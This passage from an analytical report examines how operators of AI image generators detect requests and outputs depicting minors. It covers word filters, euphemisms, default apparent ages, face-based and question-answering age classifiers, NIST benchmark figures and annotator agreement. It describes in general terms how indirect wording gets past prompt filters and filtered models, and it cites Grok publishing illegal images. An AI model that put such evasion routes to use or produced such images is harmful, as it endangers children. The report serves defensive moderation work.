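xAI had explained its general approach before the dispute. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) argues that a model has so little context that it often can't tell malignant intent from curiosity. The company therefore instructs the model to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, and lists child sexual exploitation among the examples. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the aim as refusing clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". It also describes separate input filters that reject some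 kinds of request, including those for CSAM, so the sentence about "girl" was not the only safeguard. The company kept the same aim in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which came out in April. That month Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs for the Americas, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that the company has "zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation".

The disputed sentence is correct as a description of English usage, since people call adult women girls, and 18- and 19-year-olds are teenagers. Creţu and colleagues also class "girl" and "teen" among the words with other meanings.

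The critics, including Ars Technica, object to what the rule permits. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, rejects the defence that Grok is a neutral tool whose users alone are to blame for illegal pictures. He argues that specific decisions by xAI's executives and engineers led to the output, and that the company bears more responsibility because Grok publishes its pictures directly on the social network X. He is writing about design decisions in general, but a written instruction on how to interpret "girl" is clearly one of them.

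The critics have the stronger argument when the request is sexual. A filter has to act on probabilities, so "not necessarily" is the wrong standard for it. If a "teenage" subject were equally likely to be any age from 13 to 19, the chance of a minor would be 71%, because five of those seven ages are under 18. Creţu and colleagues included "girl" and "teen" even in their middle list, which they designed to keep false positives low, because people so often use these words for someone underage.

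A test of intent also suits text better than pictures. A question about how grooming works may come from a worried parent or from an abuser, and the asker's purpose affects whether an answer does harm. For a picture, the test in English law is the impression it conveys. A user may intend a picture of a 19-year-old woman and receive one that most viewers would take for a 15-year-old girl.

xAI's sentence is sensible but hardly needed for requests with no sexual content, since a girl on a swing is allowed whatever her age. It matters in sexual requests, where a wrong acceptance may produce an illegal image, which is far worse than annoying an adult user who then has to try again with clearer wording.

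### Who gets refused

Word filters wrongly block some groups more than others. An accidental match inside a longer word can happen to anyone, but the other errors depend on vocabulary, which varies with people's work and families. Parents and teachers ask for images of children because they spend their days with them. Clinicians need age and anatomy terms together, so even the rule that requires both cues blocks their requests. Product names cause the same problem for shops that sell children's swimwear or underwear. Small adults and the retailers who sell them clothes can be blocked for using "petite", and their requests may be refused again if an image classifier mistakes the adults for minors.

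An average rate doesn't show how wrongful blocks are spread across users. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of requests might refuse everybody once in 50 attempts, or refuse one user in 50 every time. Paediatric nurses are likely to be much closer to being refused every time.

The concentration of false matches among certain users matters most if an operator counts flags against an account, since companies such as OpenAI ban and report users who try to generate CSAM. A nurse preparing a lecture on puberty could set off a word filter 20 times in an afternoon, and a simple count of matches would make her look like a determined offender. The precision of word matching can be as low as 6.5% for children, and it is far lower for violations. A match is therefore enough reason to refuse a request or run a slower check on it, but not to ban or report the user before a person has read the request.

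## Euphemism and unstated age: what the words leave out

A prompt filter can miss a minor for two reasons. The user may want an image of a minor and use a euphemism to avoid saying so, or the prompt may not mention age and the generator draws a young-looking person by default. Operators can catch some euphemisms by adding them to a word list, but this doesn't work for unstated age because the prompt contains no age term to add.

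### Why word lists fall behind

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examines coded expressions in 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' recommendation feeds on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video platforms. The researchers found 13 types, and at least 11.05% of the videos, about 194, had one in the title, caption, on-screen text or speech. The figure comes from videos covering several kinds of harm, so it doesn't estimate how common coded expressions are in sexual content or in prompts.

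The expressions in those videos were stable, so a platform that learned them could add them to a list. Other vocabulary changes faster. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes how lists of slurs go out of date as people invent new slurs and existing words change meaning. An old list misses abuse and flags harmless text.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, keeps a list of terms that offenders use. The IWF says some of them look like normal search terms but have a second meaning that offenders know. A filter that blocks such a word will therefore also block innocent prompts, and more of them if the word is common.

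Each new language also needs its own list. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* notes that a phrase that refers to abuse in one language may mean something entirely different when translated into English. A translated English list will therefore miss terms that exist only in the other language.

Machine learning doesn't remove the language problem. In its *Annual transparency report 2025*, the Tech Coalition, an industry group, describes a pilot to detect grooming in Korean conversations. The developers had to label more than 4 million lines of text translated from English, and they found cultural nuance hard to capture. The coalition calls the early results promising, but translated conversations presumably contain few of the euphemisms that Korean speakers use among themselves.

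### Keeping a list up to date

IWF analysts look for new terms as they work and release additions every month. IWF says they check that each term returns criminal content, a much stricter test than whether it is a synonym for "child". A term coined just after one release may still circulate for a month before member companies receive it, and longer if no analyst notices it.

The list grew from 453 words and phrases in 2019 to 5,247 in December 2020, according to IWF's *Keywords list*, largely because of one research project. Offenders are unlikely to have invented nearly 5,000 terms in a year, so the earlier list probably missed many that were already in use.

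Only members can use the list. This secrecy makes it harder for offenders to learn which terms to avoid, but it also keeps outside researchers from measuring how many innocent messages the list would flag.

Of the 57 Tech Coalition members that answered its 2025 survey, 18 keep internal lists of keywords or of hashes, the digital fingerprints of known images. Members can also share keywords and other warning signs with each other through a programme called Lantern. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 32,729 keywords and generative-AI prompts among the 983,602 signals that companies shared that year. A whole prompt is more useful than a keyword because it includes the context needed to interpret an ambiguous word.

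Operators of image generators should be careful with term lists built for search. In search, a private code can lead to a file because somebody labeled the file with it, but an image generator may never have learned what the code means. A match is therefore better evidence of what the user wants than of what the generator would draw. It may justify a closer look at the account, but the operator can't infer from it how often the term would produce an image of a minor.

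### Warnings on search terms

Some sites respond to a match on a list with a warning instead of a ban or a report. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) is a study of one such system on Pornhub in the United Kingdom.

From February 2021 the site displayed a warning whenever a search contained a term that its owner, Aylo, associated with CSAM. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that directed users to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. The list behind the warnings has more than 28,000 terms in several languages, according to IWF's *reThink chatbot evaluation*, and Aylo updates it constantly.

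Scanlan and colleagues report 4,400,960 warnings up to August 2023, but the partners' records conflict. This total uses a count of 2.19 million for the period with the chatbot. The IWF counted 2.77 million for the same period, which would bring the total to about 5 million. Some early data is also missing.

The share of searches that triggered a warning fell from an average of about 0.101% in July 2021, when the site had only the warning, to 0.080% a year later with the chatbot. Almost 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one. Far fewer users sought help. Users asked the chatbot for information 1,656 times, and the evaluators traced at least 68 calls or chats with the support service to the project.

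These results suggest that warnings deter some people, but the size of the effect is unclear. The researchers had no data from before the warnings began, and they counted sessions, so one person could appear many times. If a user switches to a term that Aylo hasn't listed, the number of matches falls just as it would if the user had stopped searching. Adding terms to the list pushes the number up.

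In July 2023 Aylo switched the chatbot off for about a month, and the share of searches that triggered a warning averaged 0.088%, higher than in the previous July. This increase is harder to explain by a change in users' vocabulary, and it fits with the chatbot having deterred some searches. But Aylo had also changed the wording of the warning in May and June 2023, so the chatbot was not the only difference between the two periods.

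Warnings suit ambiguous terms better than bans do, because a mistaken warning harms an innocent user less than a mistaken ban. An operator can therefore use a longer list of terms for warnings than for bans. In the Tech Coalition's survey, 17 members reported warning users at risk of harmful behaviour.

### Finding euphemisms from context

Researchers have tried to find euphemisms automatically from the words around them, since a code word tends to appear in the same kinds of sentence as the term it replaces. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) divides the problem into detecting which words are euphemisms and identifying what each one means. The system it describes found euphemisms that were missing from the reference list used to test it, and identified meanings from raw text without human labels.

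That approach works best when a community uses the same code repeatedly. *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* (2024) describes methods designed for established euphemisms as ineffective on expressions that criminals make up during a conversation. The earlier methods were also limited to single words, while an improvised euphemism can be a whole phrase. The 2024 system adds context, trains over several rounds and uses ChatGPT to evaluate its results.

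More recent work relies on language models from the start. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) classify coded expressions by how people encode and recover their meaning, regardless of purpose. They tested language models on 2,000 hand-labelled posts from TikTok and Bluesky, comparing instructions that included this classification with instructions that used four existing classifications or none. They conclude that a comprehensive classification helps models detect new coded language. This is plausible, since people can invent new expressions every day using the same few methods.

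Prompts are in one respect harder to interpret than the posts and forum messages in these studies, because a prompt may be a single sentence from a new account, without the replies or known community that a post may have around it. But a euphemism only works on an image generator if the generator associates it with a young-looking person. A language model trained on similar text may have learned the same association, so a filter that uses such a model may recognise a phrase that nobody has listed.

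These studies are good evidence that context helps with coded language. But none of them measures euphemisms for minors in image prompts, so they are poor evidence of what share of those euphemisms a prompt filter would catch.

### When nobody mentions age

A user can leave out age without trying to hide anything. The writers of many ICCWD captions did so, which is one reason the caption reader that Kireev and colleagues tested missed 54.1% of the pictures of children.

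People often omit what they take for granted. *A Friendly Face* (2023) discusses earlier research on a set of captioned photographs in which annotators usually mentioned a baby's race only if the baby was Black or Asian. Image generators learn from captions like these, so they can associate a word with people of a certain age even if few captions state an age. In the paper's own tests, three image generators tended to draw younger people when the prompt didn't specify an age.

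"Younger" doesn't necessarily mean under 18. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) examined 50 images per generator from the prompt "person". 76% of DALL-E 2's images showed adults aged 18 to 40, while Stable Diffusion produced a wider range of ages.

*A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives a separate figure for minors. The researchers used neutral prompts about "a human" to generate 1,016 pictures with each of three systems, then had BLIP-2, a vision-language model, label the apparent ages.

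| Apparent age | DALL-E 3 | SDXL | CoDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 97 | 13 | 4 |
| 18–44 | 464 | 597 | 6 |
| 45–64 | 155 | 329 | 628 |
| 65 and over | 257 | 9 | 275 |
| No age label | 43 | 68 | 103 |

An apparent minor appeared in 9.5% of DALL-E 3's pictures, against 1.3% of SDXL's and 0.4% of CoDi's. The researchers checked 100 of BLIP-2's age labels by hand and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 pictures in 1,016. Labelling mistakes could account for all the apparent minors from SDXL and CoDi, but probably not for most of the 97 from DALL-E 3.

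A word filter can't separate those 97 pictures from the rest. Blocking the word "human" would flag all 1,016 requests, with a precision of 9.5%.

Most of these pictures are harmless, but the default matters on a service that allows adult nudity, because when a sexual request omits age, the generator determines how old the person looks. The figures above come from neutral prompts and from generators released in 2022 and 2023, so they don't show how often a current system would draw a minor in response to a sexual request.

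### Changing the default

An operator could add an adult age to every sexual request that doesn't state one. This would probably reduce the number of apparent minors, but generators don't always follow a stated age. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), several children looked older than the prompt specified, including an 11-year-old girl who appeared to be 14 to 16. The paper attributes this to a general tendency towards teenage and young-adult faces. A handful of images is weak evidence for that, and the tendency evidently doesn't affect all ages alike, since the elderly subjects in the same tests had exaggerated wrinkles.

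What a model draws by default also depends on its training data. Creţu and colleagues trained generators from scratch with and without a filter that removed pictures of children. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that the unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby when given the prompt "mother". In pictures from the filtered models, the babies disappeared and the women looked noticeably older.

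The filter probably removed many young women along with the children. On CC3M it deleted 27.2% of the images, although only about 7% of the collection shows a child, so roughly three-quarters of the deleted images had no child. Mothers also tend to appear in photographs with their children, and the filter removed those pictures correctly. Whichever cause mattered more, the apparent age changed while the prompt stayed the same. An operator who measures how often a prompt produces minors would have to measure again after retraining the generator.

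Filtering the training data doesn't solve the problem of euphemism. Creţu and colleagues found that indirect wording could still get models trained on filtered data to produce images of children wearing glasses, which they used as a harmless proxy. The children in these images also looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, which moves some of them closer to 18, where it is harder to tell a minor from an adult.

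### The same picture gets the same verdict

An output-side check that receives only the picture has no access to the wording. If x is the picture and g is the check, the verdict is

g(x)

and the prompt p doesn't appear in it. Suppose that one user asks openly for a nine-year-old, a second uses a euphemism and a third doesn't mention age, and all three requests happen to produce an identical picture. A check with fixed settings gives all three the same verdict. If it recognises the child, the euphemism has gained the second user nothing. If it misses the child, even the explicit age in the first request can't correct the mistake.

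This holds only if the picture is the sole input. Kireev and colleagues tested a face-based age estimator on pictures alone, so rewriting every caption in ICCWD would not have changed its estimates. Some visual question-answering models can take the prompt along with the picture. The prompt may help such a model recognise a child whose face is hidden, but it may also mislead the model if it falsely states that the person is an adult.

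Wording can still affect the error rate indirectly, because it changes which pictures the generator makes. If one group of prompts produces clear portraits and another produces distant figures in a crowd, the check will probably miss more children in the second group. A longer word list will not correct these misses, because they come from visual errors, such as an undetected face or a wrong age estimate.

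## How an image classifier estimates apparent age

An image classifier estimates age from the picture alone, and researchers have tested three designs. A face-based age estimator predicts an age for every face it finds. A face-and-body estimator also uses the person's body. A visual question-answering model takes the picture and a question, such as whether the picture contains a child, and outputs a text answer.

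### Estimating age from faces

A face-based estimator works in two stages. A face detector marks the position of each face in the picture, and a second model predicts an age from that face's pixels. Kireev and colleagues believe that most systems for detecting minors in images use this design.

The estimator produces ages, but the operator needs a yes or a no. If the detector finds n faces and the model gives them ages a₁ to aₙ, the usual decision rule is

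flag the picture if min(a₁, …, aₙ) < t

where t is the threshold, typically 18. For a family portrait with estimated ages of 41, 38 and 9, the minimum is 9, so the check flags the picture. The rule uses the youngest age because a single child is enough to make the picture a depiction of a child.

Using the minimum age estimate also makes false positives more common in pictures of groups. If a model wrongly puts 2% of adult faces below 18, it flags 2% of pictures that show one adult. If its errors are independent, it flags about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of pictures that show ten adults.

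Some estimators give an age band instead of a single number. FairFace, one of the models that Creţu and colleagues tested, sorts faces into bands such as 3–9, 10–19 and 20–29. The researchers counted everyone in the 10–19 band as a child, so their check flags an 18-year-old even when FairFace chooses the correct band.

### Lower bound or midpoint

Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, returns an age range for each of the 100 largest faces in a picture. A range has no single age to compare with t, so Kireev and colleagues tried two rules. If l is the bottom of a face's range and h is the top, then

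- the lower-bound rule flags the picture if l is below t for any face;
- the midpoint rule flags the picture if (l + h)/2 is below t for any face.

Suppose a classifier estimates that the only face in a picture is between 16 and 24 years old, and the threshold t is 18. The lower-bound rule flags the picture because 16 is below 18, but the midpoint rule does not because the midpoint is 20.

On ICCWD, the lower-bound rule had a TPR of 64.1% and an FPR of 5.1%, compared with 61.0% and 2.5% for the midpoint rule. Switching to the lower bound finds about 50 more pictures of children but adds about 215 false positives, so roughly one in five of the extra flags is correct.

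Kireev and colleagues preferred the lower-bound rule because it found more children, which is a sensible choice for sexual pictures. An operator who also runs the age check on harmless pictures might prefer the midpoint, which halves the false positives but lowers the true positive rate by three percentage points.

### Raising the threshold

An operator can also detect more depicted minors by raising the threshold t above 18. The check then flags people who appear to be in their early twenties, which catches some of the teenagers whose ages the model overestimated.

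This worked poorly on ICCWD. Kireev and colleagues found that raising the TPR from 64.1% to 74.9% multiplied the FPR by 5.5, to about 28%. The likelihood ratio of the extra flags is

(74.9 − 64.1) / (28.1 − 5.1) ≈ 0.5

The higher threshold finds about 180 more pictures that show a child and wrongly flags about 1,900 more that don't, so about 9% of the extra flags are correct. At the original threshold, 7% of the pictures that passed the check showed a child, so the higher threshold does only slightly better than picking from those pictures at random. So many of the extra flags are wrong probably because web photographs include many adults in their twenties and thirties, and a higher threshold flags them along with the remaining teenagers.

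If the threshold t is set high enough, the check flags every picture in which Rekognition detects a face. The true positive rate is then 84.5%, and the false positive rate is 72.1%. No threshold can raise the true positive rate further, because Rekognition detects no face in the other 15.5% of the pictures that show a child.

### When the detector finds no face

The decision rule is undefined for a picture in which the detector finds no face, because an empty list has no minimum, so the programmer has to choose an answer. Kireev and colleagues chose "no child", as did Creţu and colleagues for the face-based estimators in their tests.

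That choice accounts for more than 40% of Rekognition's misses. The table breaks down ICCWD by Rekognition's results under the lower-bound rule with t = 18. The counts are calculated from the published rates and rounded to the nearest ten.

| What Rekognition found | Pictures with a child | Pictures without a child | Share with a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one face with a range starting below 18 | 1,070 | 420 | 72% |
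| Faces, all with ranges starting at 18 or above | 340 | 5,540 | 6% |
| No face | 260 | 2,310 | 10% |

When Rekognition finds no face in a picture, it makes no judgement of age, so "no face found" should not count as "no child". Such a picture is more likely to show a child than one in which Rekognition finds faces and judges them all to be adult.

Counting a picture without a detected face as "child" would also be a mistake on a general service. It would raise the true positive rate to 79.6% and the false positive rate to 33.0%, and nine in ten of the extra flags would be wrong. It would still find more additional children per false positive than raising the threshold does.

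A better design lets the check answer "no estimate" and sends pictures that get this answer to another check that doesn't depend on faces. An object detector can keep pictures of landscapes and furniture out of this group. The detector that Kireev and colleagues used to select pictures for ICCWD can recognise body parts, statues and cartoons, and it identified a person in every picture in the last row of the table. If a picture with no estimate is sexual and no other check can show that the person looks adult, the operator has good reason to block it.

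### Adding evidence from the body

Body proportions can indicate age when a face is hidden or turned away. One version of the age-estimation model MiVOLO detects both faces and bodies and predicts each person's age. Creţu and colleagues applied the same rule to this version, flagging a picture if the lowest age predicted from any face or body was below 18. A picture defaulted to "no child" only if MiVOLO found neither a face nor a body.

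On ICCWD, the face-and-body version found fewer children than Rekognition did from faces alone. Its TPR was 46.9% and its FPR was 1.6%. On LAION-Face-2k, the versions with and without the body both had a TPR of 59.1%, and their FPRs were 1.3% and 1.5%, a difference of three or four pictures. Including the body could help little on that set because every picture in it has a detected face.

These figures don't show that bodies are poor evidence of age. MiVOLO had the lowest FPR of the main checks on both sets, which suggests that it tends to overestimate young people's ages, or at least rarely underestimates adults' ages. If so, a threshold of 18 is too low for it, and a higher one might find many more children without wrongly flagging too many adults. Creţu and colleagues report results for the age estimators only at a threshold of 18, except for FairFace, which uses age bands, so part of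 the difference between any two estimators may come from the threshold.

### Asking a model whether the picture shows a child

A visual question-answering model combines an image model with a language model. The image model converts the picture into numbers, which the language model processes along with a question to write an answer. Creţu and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open model from 2023, whether the image contained a child, and required a yes or no answer.

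This design doesn't need a visible face. A model can in principle use cues such as a small hand, a playground or one person's height relative to another's. It can also classify a drawing of a child as a child.

The yes-or-no format gives operators no estimated age, and so no t to adjust. They can reword the question or choose a different model. With an open model, they could also set a threshold on the probability it assigns to "yes", but Creţu and colleagues used only the answer.

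They tested several versions of LLaVA on ICCWD. Llama, Mistral and Vicuna are the language models used in these versions, and 7B and 13B are sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All figures are percentages.

| Version of LLaVA | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 7B with Llama | 87.9 | 10.9 |
| 7B with Llama, definition of a child in the question | 84.2 | 7.7 |
| 7B with Mistral | 87.8 | 6.6 |
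| 7B with Vicuna | 90.0 | 8.0 |
| 13B with Vicuna | 88.3 | 8.3 |

The definition given to the model was that a child is anyone under 18, real or fictional. It led to fewer "yes" answers, both for pictures with children and for pictures without them, even though it expressly includes older teenagers and cartoon characters. An operator therefore has to test any change of wording, even one that only seems to make the question clearer.

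The version with Mistral found practically the same number of children as the 7B model with Llama and made about 355 fewer false positives, a reduction of 39%. A service that blocks flagged images would therefore wrongly block noticeably fewer of them. Creţu and colleagues say that none of the other versions performed significantly better than the 7B model with Llama, which is fair for the true positive rate (TPR), where the largest gain was about two points, but not for false positives. The larger model did no better than the smaller one with the same language model.

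Speed is not much of an obstacle. LLaVA with Llama took 0.16 seconds per picture, while Rekognition took about half a second over the internet and costs about a tenth of a cent per picture. LLaVA needs a graphics processor with about 17 gigabytes of memory, but several of the age estimators need only one gigabyte.

Much higher detection rates for this design come from easier tests. Creţu and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Caetano and colleagues that reports a 99.0% detection rate for visual question answering. That study counted only real children and measured detection only on pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family". People presumably use those words most often when a child is the obvious subject, so a model will find such children more easily than one in the background of a street scene.

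LLaVA is also much older than the models in current commercial systems, such as the OpenAI safety reasoning model that judges pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. LLaVA's error rates are weak evidence of that model's accuracy. A newer model may well be more accurate, but the operator would have to test this on pictures labelled for apparent age.

### Why the ranking changes between datasets

The next table compares the main checks on both datasets, in per cent. The estimator cvut_003 comes from the Czech Technical University in Prague.

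| Check on the picture | ICCWD: TPR | ICCWD: FPR | LAION-Face-2k: TPR | LAION-Face-2k: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.1 | 5.1 | 86.1 | 7.1 |
| cvut_003 | 63.7 | 3.3 | 75.9 | 1.9 |
| MiVOLO, face and body | 46.9 | 1.6 | 59.1 | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-7B with Llama | 87.9 | 10.9 | 80.2 | 3.0 |

LLaVA finds the most children on ICCWD, by more than 20 points. On LAION-Face-2k, Rekognition finds the most and LLaVA comes second.

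Rekognition's TPR is 22 points higher on LAION-Face-2k than on ICCWD, mostly because it rarely has to work without a face on LAION-Face-2k. Up to 15.5 of those points could come from the ICCWD pictures in which it finds no face, and the rest may come from larger or clearer faces in LAION-Face-2k. The rule for turning Rekognition's age range into a single age may also differ slightly, because the ICCWD figures use the lower bound, while Creţu and colleagues describe a midpoint rule in their appendix. But the choice of rule changed the TPR on ICCWD by only three points, so it can't explain a 22-point gain.

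LLaVA's TPR was 7.7 points lower on LAION-Face-2k than on ICCWD, which is harder to explain. Its FPR also fell, from 10.9% to 3.0%, so it answered "yes" less often to both kinds of picture. LLaVA may have done better on ICCWD partly because it had trained on some of the pictures. Its training included 595,000 images from CC3M, the collection ICCWD was drawn from, and 1,983 of them are in ICCWD. When Creţu and colleagues repeated the test without those pictures, the TPRs changed by no more than two or three points and the ranking stayed the same. That change is much smaller than the 7.7-point drop, so the overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

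On LAION-Face-2k, Rekognition found only 14 more children than LLaVA, a difference that could be due to chance, and it wrongly flagged about 124 pictures, compared with 52 for LLaVA. So an operator who wants to block few images by mistake might reasonably choose LLaVA.

The dataset that looks more like an image generator's output is the better guide to how well an age estimator will work on it. Images from a service whose users mostly ask for portraits resemble LAION-Face-2k. If users ask for beach scenes, cartoons and figures seen from behind, the images are closer to ICCWD, and an estimator that depends on faces will probably miss many of the children.

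### How far the estimates are from true age

The tests on web pictures combine two tasks, finding a person and judging the person's age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the second task almost in isolation, in a continuing evaluation to which developers anywhere can submit age-estimation software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices.

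Most of these are posed portraits, and the software rarely fails to produce an estimate. In the August 2025 update, the highest failure rate for any algorithm on any of the four collections was 4.3%, and most rates were close to zero. On ICCWD, by contrast, Rekognition found no face in about a quarter of the pictures.

The main measure is mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photographs, the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 update had mean errors of 2.2 to 5.9 years. Accuracy has improved since 2014, when, according to NIST, the best algorithm had a mean error of 4.3 years on a collection of visa photographs and put 67% of people within five years of their true age. By 2024 the best mean error on the same collection was 3.1 years.

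An algorithm that does well on one kind of photograph can do badly on another. Hanaoka and colleagues report that, for people in the same age group, one algorithm had a mean error of 2.8 years on arrest photographs and 10.5 years on visa photographs. They conclude that no algorithm is best everywhere, and that sex, region of birth and image quality all affect accuracy. In the February 2026 update, the lowest mean error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

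Face size may affect age estimates in generated scenes, where people can be far from the viewer. NIST (2026) gives the average distance between the eyes as 69 pixels in the visa photographs and 38 in the border photographs, which also have poor lighting and turned heads. NIST has since begun to report mean error by this distance (Biometric Update, *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*), but it uses arrest photographs. These are portraits, so the results won't measure how well an estimator handles a small face in a crowd.

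### Safety margins above 18

An average error of two or three years is large when the threshold is 18 and the person is 17. If an estimator's errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of 2.4 years, it would classify about 37% of 17-year-olds as 18 or older. Staff who sell alcohol have the same difficulty judging age by eye, so many shops ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. NIST calls the equivalent rule for software Challenge-25, which sets t to 25 in the decision rule to catch people under 18.

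NIST uses "false positive" for cases where the software estimates a minor's age as 25 or older. In a check for children, this error is a miss. The table gives results from Hanaoka and colleagues for immigration-office photographs, with the percentages converted to misses and flags. They are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Algorithm | Mean error, ages 18–24 (years) | 17-year-olds missed, t = 25 | 20-year-olds flagged, t = 25 | 17-year-olds missed, t = 28 | 20-year-olds flagged, t = 28 |
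|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 2.2 | 2.4% | 88.0% | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 2.3 | 4.8% | 83.2% | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| cvut_003 | 2.4 | 5.1% | 83.8% | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| Idemia 002 | 2.6 | 1.9% | 89.8% | 0.7% | 96.7% |
| Hzailu 001 | 5.9 | 52.2% | 28.3% | 26.3% | 55.5% |

Mean error is a poor guide to the number of misses. Innovatrics 001 has a smaller mean error than Idemia 002 but misses 17-year-olds two and a half times as often at a threshold of 25. To miss a 17-year-old at that threshold, a classifier must overestimate their age by about eight years, and an average gives little information about errors that large. If the errors of cvut_003 followed the bell curve in the earlier example, it would miss about 0.4% of 17-year-olds at 25, but it missed 5.1%. Part of the gap comes from groups of people for whom it does much worse than average.

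Younger children are easier. With t at 25, cvut_003 missed 1.3% of 14-year-olds, about a quarter of its rate for 17-year-olds.

The best results have changed little since the August 2025 update. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that a Dermalog algorithm had the lowest Challenge-25 rate in May 2026, at 1.7%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. That figure is probably for 17-year-olds, since Biometric Update's rates for the first round in 2024 match NIST's results for that age. If so, the difference between Dermalog's result and Idemia's earlier 1.9% is within the margin of error.

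The margin causes young adults to be wrongly flagged. With t at 25, the four more accurate algorithms in the table flag between 83% and 90% of 20-year-olds, and raising t to 28 flags nearly all of them. The operator can't check the age of a person in a generated picture against a driving licence, as a shop can with a customer, so it has to block the picture or generate another.

That drawback is easier to justify for sexual pictures, because a user who asks for an adult nude loses very little if the subject looks older than expected. The operator should apply the margin only after another check has found sexual content.

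An operator who wants to choose the margin needs an estimator that outputs an age. Hanaoka and colleagues also let developers submit software that directly classifies whether a person is above a given age. This software did no better than comparing an estimated age with the limit, so an operator loses no accuracy by using an estimated age and choosing t later.

NIST's rates don't transfer directly to generated pictures, partly because NIST scores each estimate against the person's true age. Some 17-year-olds look 25 to nearly everyone. NIST counts an estimate of 25 for such a person as an error, but it would be correct for a generated picture, where only apparent age counts. In this respect, NIST's figures may overstate the relevant errors. However, NIST's photographs are far easier to analyze than most generated scenes, and a margin doesn't help when the detector misses a child's face.

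The right threshold t therefore depends on the estimator and on the pictures. At 25, Idemia 002 misses one 17-year-old in 50 and Hzailu 001 misses more than half, so a rule requiring a threshold of 25 would guarantee little. An operator can set t more reliably by having people judge the apparent ages in a sample of its own generator's harmless pictures and choosing the lowest threshold that keeps misses acceptably rare.

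## Which people and pictures image classifiers misjudge

A 17-year-old can look the same as a 19-year-old, so neither people nor software can place everyone on the correct side of 18 from a picture. Apparent age means the age viewers would give, so a classifier can only be as consistent as the viewers whose judgement it has to match.

### How reliably people judge age

Experts have particular trouble judging the age of people who have passed puberty. In *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009) tested specialists on pornographic photographs of such people and report major uncertainty about whether a person was over or under 18. They also warn that using signs of sexual maturity to decide can be very dangerous.

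*The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021) describes a study in which pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists judged age poorly, and no better than lay people, from photographs of known adults taken from licensed websites. If everyone shown was an adult, the errors must have been adults mistaken for minors, so the study is evidence about false blocks, not missed children. It suggests that expert witnesses would add little to a jury's judgement of age, though it gives no reason to think that jurors judge age well.

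In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2017), Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues measured agreement between coders on real police evidence. Four police employees and an experienced researcher separately judged whether images from one closed case were indecent images of children. Kloess and colleagues compared the judgments of every pair of coders, using between 1,212 and 2,233 images per pair.

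The pairs agreed on 87% to 95% of images, but their kappas ranged from only 0.39 to 0.73. The researchers considered four of the ten pairs acceptable. Overall agreement looked high because most of the images were plainly not illegal. When at least one member of a pair classed an image as illegal, both did so only 30% to 60% of the time.

Some of those disputes were about indecency, because the coders judged age and content together, but age was still a large part of the problem. In later group discussions, the police employees described great difficulty with adolescents. Among the images they discussed, 17 of the 20 on which all five coders had agreed showed prepubescent children, compared with nine of the 36 disputed images.

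None of the four police employees judged such images as part of their current job, so the 2021 study used five forensic analysts who do it daily. The analysts estimated an age for each of 99 images that the head of their unit chose from closed cases. On a scale where 1 means identical estimates, their agreement was 0.63, or 0.73 excluding consistent differences between analysts, such as one always guessing older. One analyst's estimates averaged 4.1 years and another's 7.7 for the same images. The gap between the highest and lowest estimate for an image was typically four to five years.

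No analyst estimated anyone in the set to be over 16, so these gaps would rarely have changed whether an image was judged to show a child. A five-year gap matters much more at 17, and the analysts described 16 to 20 as the borderline ages. The study shows that trained people's age estimates can differ by years, but it didn't test how often they disagree about whether a person is under 18.

One analyst said he finds it hard to class anyone of about 15 or over as a child, because he has to be satisfied that a jury would be confident too. That standard is sensible for a prosecution but poor for training data. A classifier trained on police labels might learn not to flag older teenagers whom the police left out only because they couldn't prove their age.

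### Why two annotators agreed on nearly every picture

The ICCWD annotators reached a kappa of about 0.98 partly because they discussed their disagreements and partly because most people in web photographs are obviously adults or obviously young children.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for how many of the pictures are easy to label. Suppose two annotators agree on every clear picture and toss a coin on every borderline one. If 3% of the pictures are borderline, they disagree on 1.5% of all pictures, and their kappa is about 0.95 if the share of children is the same as in ICCWD. If half the pictures are borderline and half of all labels are "child", they disagree on a quarter of the pictures, and their kappa is 0.5.

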